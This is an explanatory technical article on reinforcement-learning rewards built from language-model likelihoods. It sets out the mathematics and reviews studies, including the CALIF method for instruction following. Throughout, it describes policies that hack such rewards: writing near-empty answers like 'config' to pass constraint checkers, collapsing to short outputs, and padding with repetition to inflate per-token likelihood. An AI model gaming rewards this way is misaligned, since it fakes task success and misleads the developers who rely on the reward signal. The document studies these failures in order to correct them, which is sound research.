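# How policies exploit rewards computed from another language model's likelihoods

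## How a language model's likelihood becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each text it writes a score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more common. A short program can compute the reward for a math problem with a known answer, but there is no such program for a story, a plan or a book review, and human ratings take time and money. Some researchers therefore base the reward on the probability of a piece of text, which every language model already computes. They reward the model in training when another model assigns a high probability to its writing, or when its writing raises the probability the other model assigns to some other text, such as a correct answer.

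The policy is the language model being trained. The scorer is the model whose probabilities determine the reward, and it may be an unrelated model, a copy of the policy from before training, or the policy itself. Unless the scorer is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same throughout training, the way the reward is measured changes while the policy learns. An exploit is a change in the policy's output that raises the reward without improving what the reward's designers wanted to measure. Many documented exploits follow directly from how likelihood is calculated.

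### Predictable text and compressible text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually occurred:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model can assign probabilities to text it didn't write. One pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a finished passage, each conditional on the actual tokens before it. Engineers call this teacher forcing. It takes far less compute than having a second model write out a judgment, which is a large part of its appeal.

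A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to work with, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. No probability exceeds one, so every term is zero or negative, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable text. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a mean per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that mean with its sign reversed:

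$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

With natural logarithms, a mean log-probability of −2.0 per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

The same quantity is also a file size. Arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s, gives every possible text its own slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as the text's probability, and stores the text as a binary fraction inside that slice. A wide slice needs few digits. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, a benchmark that grades models by how well they compress newly published text, write the ideal length in bits as

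$$B=-\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A text's ideal code length in bits is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed and the logarithm taken in base 2, so the more predictable a text is to the scorer, the more the scorer can compress it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Real arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal, with an overhead that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts at 2 bits for an entire text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that ordinary pretraining therefore amounts to training a compressor, since it teaches a model to raise the probability of the next token.

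A text's likelihood under a language model does not directly measure its quality. In Tan and colleagues' compression results, the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma-4-31B needs 9.17% of the original file size to store English fiction, 6.98% for English encyclopedia articles and 3.16% for C++ code. The percentage for code is about a third of that for fiction, but this doesn't mean the code is better written. The benchmark is sound because it compares models on the same texts. A likelihood reward instead compares texts using the same scoring model, or nearly the same one, and the benchmark does not validate that use.

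### Three designs

Likelihood rewards differ in which text the scorer rates. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's output, $a$ is a fixed target text (such as a reference answer or a book's real next chapter), and $p_S$ denotes the scorer's probabilities.

The simplest design rates the policy's own writing:

$$R=\log p_S(y\mid x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the output in tokens. An early case comes from Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*. They trained a model to write questions about a document, and as a reward for fluency they used the negative perplexity of each question under a language model that they had trained separately beforehand. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, rewarded the undivided sum under the frozen base model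 from which the policy started. The mean per token appears in the work of Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, again with a frozen copy of the policy as scorer. Their policy had to answer requests under constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers, and a program that checks only the constraint gives full credit to an answer that ignores the request. So they had the scorer rate the response given the request alone, without the constraint.

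In the second design the policy's output is only context. The scorer reads it and then rates the target text:

$$R=\log p_S(a\mid x,y)$$

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards based on the likelihood of a reference answer. The policy writes a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer. The reward is the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning, the logarithm of that probability, or the logarithm divided by the answer's length. The plain probability equals the chance that an answer sampled from the policy would match the reference exactly, so on average it gives the same reward as a right-or-wrong check. For long answers, however, it is too small to be a useful reward. If each of 100 reference tokens has probability one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$,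 and reasoning that doubles this figure barely changes the reward. The natural logarithm of the same probability is −69.3, and doubling the probability adds 0.69 whatever the starting point.

The scorer in these experiments is the policy itself, with its current weights. Each update therefore makes helpful reasoning more common, but it also trains the policy directly to predict the reference answer after whatever reasoning it wrote, much as supervised fine-tuning would. As a result, the reward can rise without the reasoning becoming more useful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists other variants. Some convert the perplexity of the reference into a rank among the sampled outputs, and others give more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most across samples.

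The third design subtracts. It pays for information gain, meaning how much more probable the target text becomes once the scorer has read the policy's output:

$$R=\log p_S(a\mid x,y)-\log p_S(a\mid x)$$

The same subtraction has long been an option for scoring multiple-choice tests of language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as a form of pointwise mutual information. Each answer is scored by how much the question raises its probability, so an answer gains nothing from being likely regardless of the question.

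*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference as a reward in pretraining. The policy writes a short thought before the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward is the log-probability of the real next token with the thought minus its log-probability without it. The policy computes the first term, and a slowly updated copy of the policy computes the second. After each training step, the copy's new weights are 99.9% its old weights and 0.1% the policy's. The copy lags by design, because a frozen copy would end up too far from the changing policy, while one that matched the policy exactly would shrink the difference toward zero and, according to the paper, "invite degenerate strategies".

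Information gain can also take the form of a ratio. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a novel, and measured by what percentage the plan lowered the perplexity of the chapter that the novelist really wrote:

$$I=\Big[1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_S(a\mid x,y)}{\mathrm{PPL}_S(a\mid x)}\Big]\times100$$

The scorer was a copy of the policy, frozen at the start of training. Since perplexity is an exponential of a mean, the percentage improvement $I$ depends only on how much the plan raises the mean log-likelihood per token. If that increase is $\Delta$, then $I=100\,(1-e^{-\Delta})$. The reward reached its maximum of 1 at an improvement of 2%, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of only about 0.02 per token but adds up to about 40 units of log-likelihood over a chapter of 2,000 tokens.

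| Work | Text that the scorer rates | Scorer | Weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | the policy's question | separately trained language model | frozen |
| Mittal and colleagues | the policy's response | base model | frozen |
| Yoon and colleagues | the policy's response | copy of the policy | frozen |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | reference answer | the policy itself | change with every step |
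| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | next token, with and without a thought | the policy, and a lagging copy | change, the copy slowly |
| Gurung and Lapata | real next chapter, with and without a plan | copy of the policy | frozen |

### From reward to update

All these rewards feed some form of policy-gradient training. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, the scorer supplies a reward for each, and the training step raises or lowers the probability of each output in proportion to a weight. The raw reward could serve as the weight, but the updates would be very noisy. Most current methods use a group-relative advantage instead: the output's reward minus the average reward of the outputs for that prompt, often divided by the group's standard deviation. With $G$ outputs, Hatamizadeh and colleagues write

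$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

which works out to exactly the output's own reward minus the average of the other $G-1$.

Only differences within the group therefore affect the advantages, and adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect. This is one reason some apparent corrections don't change how the policy ranks outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the differences. Four outputs with mean log-likelihoods of −1.52, −1.50, −1.50 and −1.48 receive the same advantages as four outputs at −2.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. If a group is otherwise uniform, a trick that raises the mean log-likelihood by 0.02 receives the same advantage as a real improvement fifty times larger.

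The policy also has to sample an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. When the scorer is a separate model, no gradient passes back through it to indicate which words would raise the reward. Instead, the policy generates samples, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Sums favour short text and means favour repetition

Whether the reward divides log-likelihood by length determines which exploit is available. Suppose a policy writes a 10-token passage with an average log-probability of −2.0 per token under the scorer. It could stop there, append three more copies of the passage, or instead write a substantive 40-token answer that averages −1.5. The 30 copied tokens would average −0.1, because the passage is already in the scorer's context. Without dividing by length, stopping scores highest, with a total of −20 against −23 for repetition and −60 for the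 substantive answer. With division, repetition scores highest, averaging about −0.58 against −2.0 for stopping and −1.5 for the substantive answer.

| Text | Tokens | Sum | Mean per token | Perplexity | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, once | 10 | −20 | −2.0 | 7.4 | 28.9 |
| Passage and three further copies | 40 | −23 | −0.575 | 1.8 | 33.2 |
| Substantive answer | 40 | −60 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 86.6 |

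Ranked by the sum, the bare passage comes first at −20, the repeated passage is slightly lower at −23, and the substantive answer is last by a wide margin. Ranked by the mean, the repeated passage beats the bare one, −0.575 to −2.0, and easily beats the substantive answer. A single extra copy would have been enough, since two copies average −1.05, and more copies keep raising the mean toward −0.1. As the column of bits shows, three extra copies add only about four bits to the compressed length, roughly what it takes to record "the same again, three times", but they quadruple the number of tokens over which the mean spreads the original's log-probability.

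The figure of −0.1 for a copied token, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%, is realistic because exact copying is among the easiest things for a language model to predict. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested 100 people and the small language model GPT-2 on stretches of spoken stories, 40 to 100 words long, repeated up to three times. People guessed the next word a little better with each repetition, while GPT-2 was close to perfect after one presentation. Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's performance to attention heads, components that find the previous occurrence of the current word and read off the word that followed it. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) also reports that when researchers gave a language model the same text a second time, its estimates of how surprising each word was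 fell almost to zero and no longer predicted how long human readers spent on the words.

Summed log-probabilities favor short text because each additional token adds a zero or negative term, so continuing a text can never raise its sum. Machine translation systems, which search for the most probable translation, had this problem before large language models existed. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) cites a complaint from 1990 that short English strings improperly won over longer ones. It also cites an experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne in which an exact search found that up to half of the highest-scoring translations in one standard task were empty. According to *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022), when the input constrains the output only weakly, outputs become extremely short or extremely long, depending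 on how widely the system searches.

Reinforcement learning reproduces the translation result with a large model. When Mittal and colleagues rewarded the summed log-likelihood under the frozen base model, their 4-billion-parameter policy's responses got steadily shorter during training. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell sharply. For a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the best checkpoint solved 63.5% of a set of 500 competition-style problems and the final one 19.6%. The reward rose steadily during the collapse, so the optimization was working and the policy was moving toward a bad optimum. The only change they then made was to compute the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early no longer raised the reward. With this change, the final checkpoint solved 60.0%.

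*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists three common corrections for the bias toward short outputs: dividing the sum by the length $m$, dividing by a gentler function of the length such as $(5+m)^\alpha/(5+1)^\alpha$, and adding a fixed bonus per word. Any of them can stop the bare passage in the example from winning, but none can make the substantive answer win, because the repeated passage is also 40 tokens long. Each correction treats texts of equal length the same way, so the repeated passage, with a sum of −23, still ranks above the substantive answer, with −60.

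Repetition is the easiest way for a policy to collect predictable tokens, but not the only one. *LBR* (2026), a method for recommender systems that generate product titles token by token, traces a similar bias to the assumption that all tokens carry the same amount of information. Some positions in a title allow many possible tokens and others allow very few, and dividing by length inflates the scores of long titles with many predictable positions. Boilerplate, stock phrases and restatements of the question should likewise inflate a policy's reward when it is a mean over tokens.

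### What a KL penalty does and does not prevent

Many training runs include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. With strength $\beta$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

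where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The best possible policy has a closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: treat the probability of each output as a free variable, require that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero. For every output this gives

$$R(x,y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

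with $\lambda$ a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for $\pi$,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimum is the reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it by 2007. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies an output's probability by about 22,000 relative to other outputs.

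Now let the reference model also be the scorer, and let the reward be the total log-likelihood of the policy's own text. Then $\exp(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$ is simply $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/\beta}$, and

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this for outputs of one fixed length in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. At $\beta=1$, the policy squares the reference probabilities. At $\beta=0.1$, it raises them to the eleventh power, so an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 2,048 times as probable.

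One might expect the KL penalty to hold such a policy back, since that is its usual job. Here it mostly doesn't. Rearranging the objective shows why:

$$(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The penalty contains the reference log-likelihood too, with the same sign as the reward, so both terms pull toward text that the reference model finds probable. The only resistance comes from the entropy.

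In the length example, the repeated passage has a log-likelihood of −23 and the substantive answer −60, so the reference model gives the repeated passage $e^{37}$, or about $10^{16}$, times the probability of the answer. Yet a model sampling normally may seldom write the repeated passage, because there are so many good answers. If the model could phrase the answer in more than $10^{16}$ comparably probable ways, those phrasings together would be more probable than the repeated passage. If the probabilities are squared, it would need more than $10^{32}$ phrasings. Each further increase in the exponent favours the individually most probable strings over the many ordinary ones.

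Sharpening a distribution can still help. Tomihari and Sato show that its effect on the true objective depends on how log-likelihood and real quality vary together under the sharpened distribution. Sharpening raises accuracy on reasoning tasks where the most likely solution tends to be correct, which fits the early rise that Mittal and colleagues saw before the collapse. The fixed-length theorem doesn't cover that collapse, because an ordinary policy can vary the length of its responses. If the reward is the mean log-likelihood per token, the exponent depends on length and becomes $1+1/(\beta|y|)$. At $\beta=0.001$, a value that Yoon and colleagues used, the exponent would be 3 for a 500-token response and 21 for a 50-token one.

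### Static tests on repeated text

Researchers had evidence that repetition lowers perplexity well before anyone connected the finding to rewards. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) generated 200-token texts with GPT-2 under many sampling settings and plotted the share of repeated tokens against cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Repetition rose almost linearly as cross-entropy fell. At a given cross-entropy, the sampling method and temperature made no difference, and the largest GPT-2 repeated itself only slightly less than the small one. Some of that repetition is harmless, since all English text reuses pronouns and conjunctions. The real defect was repetition of longer word sequences, which nearly disappeared once cross-entropy rose above roughly 2.5. Very high perplexity, however, made the text incoherent. Basu and colleagues therefore designed their sampler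 to hold perplexity at a chosen middle value rather than minimize it.

In a more direct test, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) edited human text for *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, repeated the last few tokens of each, and measured the perplexity under GPT2-large.

| Edit | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
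|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70.2% |
| Last token repeated 12 times | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

The averages exaggerate the effect because a few very short or strange passages have enormous perplexities (the standard deviation for the unedited set is 3,546) and account for most of the drop from 412. The last column is better evidence. Wang and colleagues count even one repeated token as a significant reduction, but it raised the perplexity of seven passages in ten. The model assigns low probability to a single repetition, but once a pattern is under way, it assigns high probability to its continuation. When ten tokens were repeated three times or more, no passage in the collection had a higher perplexity than its original.

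The same experiments showed that perplexity also depends on length and punctuation. Passages under about 25 tokens mostly had perplexities in the hundreds, while longer ones from equally good articles scored much lower. Deleting just the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280 in the set used for that test. A policy rewarded for low perplexity could therefore increase its reward considerably through length and formatting alone.

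Repetitive text can also score well under models newer and better than GPT-2. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to get several language models to write about a given concept by prompting them, fine-tuning them or altering their internal activations. They measured the perplexity of the texts with an outside model, OLMo2-13B, and had a larger model rate their fluency, which it did in reasonable agreement with human raters. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. One model, steered toward carrots, repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." Such text reads terribly but is very easy to predict. Some of the fine-tuned models wrote ornate, fluent sentences that scored badly because their wording was unusual. A cruder measure, the number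 of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81.

The zero describes what happens when a collection contains many degenerate texts. These texts came from models that someone had deliberately pushed away from their normal behavior, so perplexity may still be useful on ordinary prose. But a policy rewarded for being predictable can produce a similarly degenerate collection by itself. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded mean log-likelihood directly, the policy began to repeat phrases.

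## A bonus for likely responses that produced long, repetitive text

Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly to try to fix a different exploit. In their instruction-following task, a program called the verifier checks only whether a response meets the constraints, and the easiest way to satisfy many constraints is to write almost nothing. One request was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. A policy trained on the verifier reward alone passed the check with the single word "config".

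Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had already reported this problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They built IFBench, a benchmark of 300 requests with constraints from 58 new templates, and trained policies on verifier rewards. The policies met more constraints, but an AI judge rated their answers lower than before training. One policy had to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits while using certain words and highlighting at least six passages. It repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and didn't address the problem.

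To fix this, they added a separate reward model, trained on preferences, which raised or lowered the reward of any response that satisfied the verifier. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.5 before training, 21.3 after training on constraints alone and 31.6 with the reward model added. But adding the reward model lowered the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30. Yoon and colleagues wanted to prevent a similar loss of quality without running another model.

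### The term that a verifier leaves out

Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for the constraints and $y$ for the response. Bayes' rule splits the probability of a response that suits both:

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(c\mid x,y)\;p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one that maximizes

$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term is high when the response meets the constraints, and the verifier reward serves as a substitute for it. The second term is the log-likelihood of the response given the request alone, which the verifier reward doesn't measure. A policy can therefore receive full reward for text that would be a very strange reply to the request.

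Measurements by Yoon and colleagues fit this account. They compared publicly released versions of three OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning that included verifiable constraints. In all three cases, the later version met more constraints, but AI judges rated its responses lower, and the earlier version assigned those responses a lower likelihood given the request. The same happened when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Training on constraints alone raised its IFBench score from 22.22% to 41.44%, but the mean log-likelihood per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and judged quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 10.

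The obvious repair is to put the missing term back. The direct bonus does this as follows:

$$R=r_{\text{ver}}+0.1\,e^{\ell}\quad\text{if } r_{\text{ver}}>0,\qquad R=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

Here $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the fraction of constraints the response satisfies, and $\ell$ is the response's mean log-likelihood per token given the request without its constraints. The scorer is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The exponential of $\ell$ is the reciprocal of perplexity and lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.1.

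Training used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, eight sampled outputs per prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. With the direct bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's mean log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68. Its judged quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no likelihood term. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Since that average is 82% of the limit, many responses probably ran until the limit cut them off. The IFBench score still rose, to 36.78%.

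The clearest sign of repetition is that the fraction of distinct two-token sequences in a response fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Multiplying these fractions by the average lengths gives a rough estimate of 345 distinct pairs per response before training and 297 after it, even though the responses became three and a half times as long.

Part of the problem is that the bonus uses the mean log-likelihood per token, which favors repetition, whereas the term in Bayes' rule that motivated it is the summed log-likelihood of the whole response. At average length, the sum fell from about −730 before training (485 tokens × −1.50) to about −1,140 after it (1,677 tokens × −0.68). The response as a whole therefore became less probable even though each token became much more predictable. Rewarding the sum would hardly have been safer, because it favors very short answers, which have few negative terms to add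 up.

### How a change of 0.03 can steer training

The bonus is tiny. It adds 0.1 × 0.223, or about 0.022, to the reward at a mean log-likelihood of −1.50, and about 0.051 at −0.68. The repetition raised the reward by about 0.03, whereas satisfying one more constraint raises it by at least 0.2, even on a prompt with five constraints. No gain in likelihood could make up for a failed constraint.

The cause is probably how training turns rewards into updates. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Yoon and colleagues did not test it. Suppose all eight outputs for a prompt satisfy every constraint. They all receive a verifier reward of 1, which drops out when training subtracts the group average, so only the bonus separates them. If seven outputs are ordinary answers at −1.50 and one is repetitive at −0.68, the repetitive one's reward is 0.028 higher. Training then divides by the group's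 standard deviation, which is only 0.01, so the repetitive output gets an advantage of +2.47 and each ordinary answer gets −0.35.

Now suppose that four outputs fail and four pass, and one of the passing outputs is repetitive. The standard deviation is about 0.55, mostly because of the difference between passing and failing. The repetitive output gets 0.97 and the other passing outputs get 0.92, a lead of 0.05 compared with 2.83 in the tied group. The bonus is therefore negligible when the outputs' verifier rewards differ, but it is the entire training signal when they tie. The same happens in ties below full marks, such as when eight outputs each satisfy three of five constraints. Tied groups are unaffected only if every output scores zero, because the bonus requires a positive verifier reward.

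Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result for a small bonus $b_i$ with coefficient $\lambda$. When the main reward is constant across a group, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(b_i-\bar b)}{\lambda s_b+\epsilon}\approx\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b}$$

where $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the bonuses and $\epsilon$ is a millionth, there to prevent division by zero. The coefficient cancels. In their own experiments the bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05, and it could still produce advantages of ordinary size.

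This argument depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which some versions of the training algorithm omit. Yoon and colleagues used the standard algorithm in a software library called verl. Users have to turn the division off to run the variant without it, according to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, so Yoon and colleagues' runs very likely included it.

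Experiments with a reward that isn't a likelihood also support this. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in text-based household tasks and added a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. Every run with a bonus coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 collapsed. The agents ended up in situations they could predict almost perfectly and completed at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents without the bonus. In those runs, every attempt in the tied groups failed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better and more varied text without the division when the reward is a noisy score from a learned model.

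### CALIF: a floor, a ceiling and a flat bonus

Yoon and colleagues kept the likelihood term but stopped giving higher rewards for higher likelihood. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), sets two bounds for each prompt before training begins. The starting policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen copy then computes each response's mean log-likelihood given the request alone. The value for the constrained response, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and the value for the unconstrained response, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound.

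During training, a response whose mean log-likelihood is below $\ell_0$ gets its verifier reward and no bonus. Between the bounds, it gets the verifier reward plus a fixed 0.1, provided it satisfied at least one constraint. Above $\ell_1$, it gets no reward, even if it satisfied every constraint. Occasionally the constrained reference is the more likely of the two, in which case there is no bonus region and only the ceiling applies.

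The lower bound represents how well the starting policy coped with the request while juggling the constraints, and training shouldn't make that worse. The reasoning behind the upper bound is that a response under constraints has no good reason to be more predictable than the policy's natural answer without them. To see the effect, take invented bounds of −1.8 and −1.1 and three responses that satisfy every constraint:

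| Mean log-likelihood | Verifier only | Direct bonus | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 (barely an answer) | 1 | 1.001 | 1 |
| −1.4 (ordinary answer) | 1 | 1.025 | 1.1 |
| −0.7 (repetitive) | 1 | 1.050 | 0 |

CALIF adds little computation. Training already runs the frozen copy for its KL penalty, so CALIF needs at most one more pass per response, with the constraints removed from the prompt.

A single sampled response is a noisy place to put a ceiling with such a harsh penalty. If the starting policy answered the bare request a second time, the new answer would exceed the first one's log-likelihood about half the time. To see whether this mattered, Yoon and colleagues drew eight responses of each kind, computed a 95% confidence interval for each mean, and built one narrower and one wider region from the ends of the intervals. The results barely changed. Removing a bound altogether was another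 matter:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met on IFBench (%) | Quality (1–10) | Mean log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
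| CALIF, narrower region | 28.67 | 4.04 | −1.47 | 582 |
| CALIF, wider region | 30.67 | 4.00 | −1.36 | 511 |

Without the lower bound, every response that satisfies a constraint and stays under the ceiling gets the bonus, whether it answers the prompt or evades it. The policy then gradually returns to the short, evasive responses that verifier-only training produces.

In the run without the upper bound, responses grew to 780 tokens and quality fell by almost half a point, even though a response above the lower bound gains nothing by becoming more predictable. Predictable padding is presumably a reliable way to clear the lower bound. The damage is much milder than with the direct bonus, which increases a little with every further repetition. Most of the harm from the direct bonus therefore seems to come from rewarding each increase in likelihood, and adding the upper bound removes the rest.

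With both bounds in place, the fraction of distinct two-token sequences was 0.698, close to the original 0.713. Likelihood alone could not have separated the good responses from the bad ones. In one example, the CALIF-trained policy's explanation of relativistic speed had a mean log-likelihood of −0.84 and earned 7 out of 10. The direct bonus produced responses that averaged −0.68 and earned less than 2. Setting the bounds separately for each prompt allows for requests that have very predictable good answers.

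CALIF scores considerably lower on constraint satisfaction than verifier-only training. Across five configurations (Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a chain of thought, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3), verifier-only training raised the average IFBench score from 26.98% to 44.93%, and CALIF raised it to 34.64%. Verifier-only training lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF raised it slightly to 4.59. Some of the IFBench points that CALIF gave up mean little, because the benchmark counts even the response "config" as a success. On prompts that a policy newly learned to pass, quality dropped by 2.05 points under verifier-only training and 0.28 under CALIF. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, which grade responses against written criteria, CALIF beat the starting policy in 40 of 45 comparisons and verifier-only training beat it in 14.

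### A stronger KL penalty, and a thousandfold range of bonuses

A simpler option would be to keep the policy closer to its starting point with a stronger KL penalty. The penalty in these runs compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model that is given the full prompt, including the constraints. Its default strength was low, at 0.001. Yoon and colleagues repeated verifier-only training of Qwen3-1.7B at strengths up to 0.05. As the penalty grew, quality recovered, but the gains in constraints met disappeared. At 0.05, quality was back at 3.98 and the policy met 23.00% of the constraints, barely more than the 22.22% it started with. CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality, and it kept most of its benefit even with no KL penalty.

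They also varied the size of CALIF's bonus from 0.001 to 1.0. Larger bonuses somewhat reduced constraint satisfaction, but every value, including the smallest, preserved the original quality. This is hard to explain if the bonus's effect is proportional to its size. With no bonus, CALIF would reduce to the verifier reward plus a ceiling. The run without a lower bound comes very close to that, since nearly every passing response under the ceiling gets the bonus. It ended with a quality of 2.16, so an extra 0.001 for landing between the bounds seems to account for most of the difference between 2.16 and about 4. Such a bonus should be negligible beside a constraint worth at least 0.2, but in tied groups, after division by the standard deviation, it would have the same effect as a bonus of 1.0. The sweep is indirect evidence, but the best available, that ties also explain the power of the direct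 bonus. Repeating the direct-bonus run without the division would settle the question.

### AI judges as the alternative, and as the measure

Yoon and colleagues also tried having a language model grade the quality of responses during training. A response received the same 0.1 bonus if it satisfied a constraint and scored above the judge's average. They tried two judges, the starting policy itself and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model.

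| Basis of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met (%) | Quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints met (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF's likelihood bounds | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge gave both policies their best quality ratings, as expected, since the training judge and the final evaluator used the same grading prompt. Policies trained with CALIF met more constraints. Including the three additional benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, even though it needs no grading instructions and generates no judgments. AI judges can also be exploited. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that a judge used as an instruction-following reward missed many false responses, which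 led to severe reward hacking.

The quality figures also depend on a judge, which limits what they can prove. They all come from one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no human ratings. The grading prompt lists depth among its criteria, which may disadvantage very short answers. But length alone can't explain the ratings, since the longest responses in the study received the lowest ones. When the same judge compared responses side by side, in both orders, CALIF won 78% of the time against verifier-only training, with ties counted as half.

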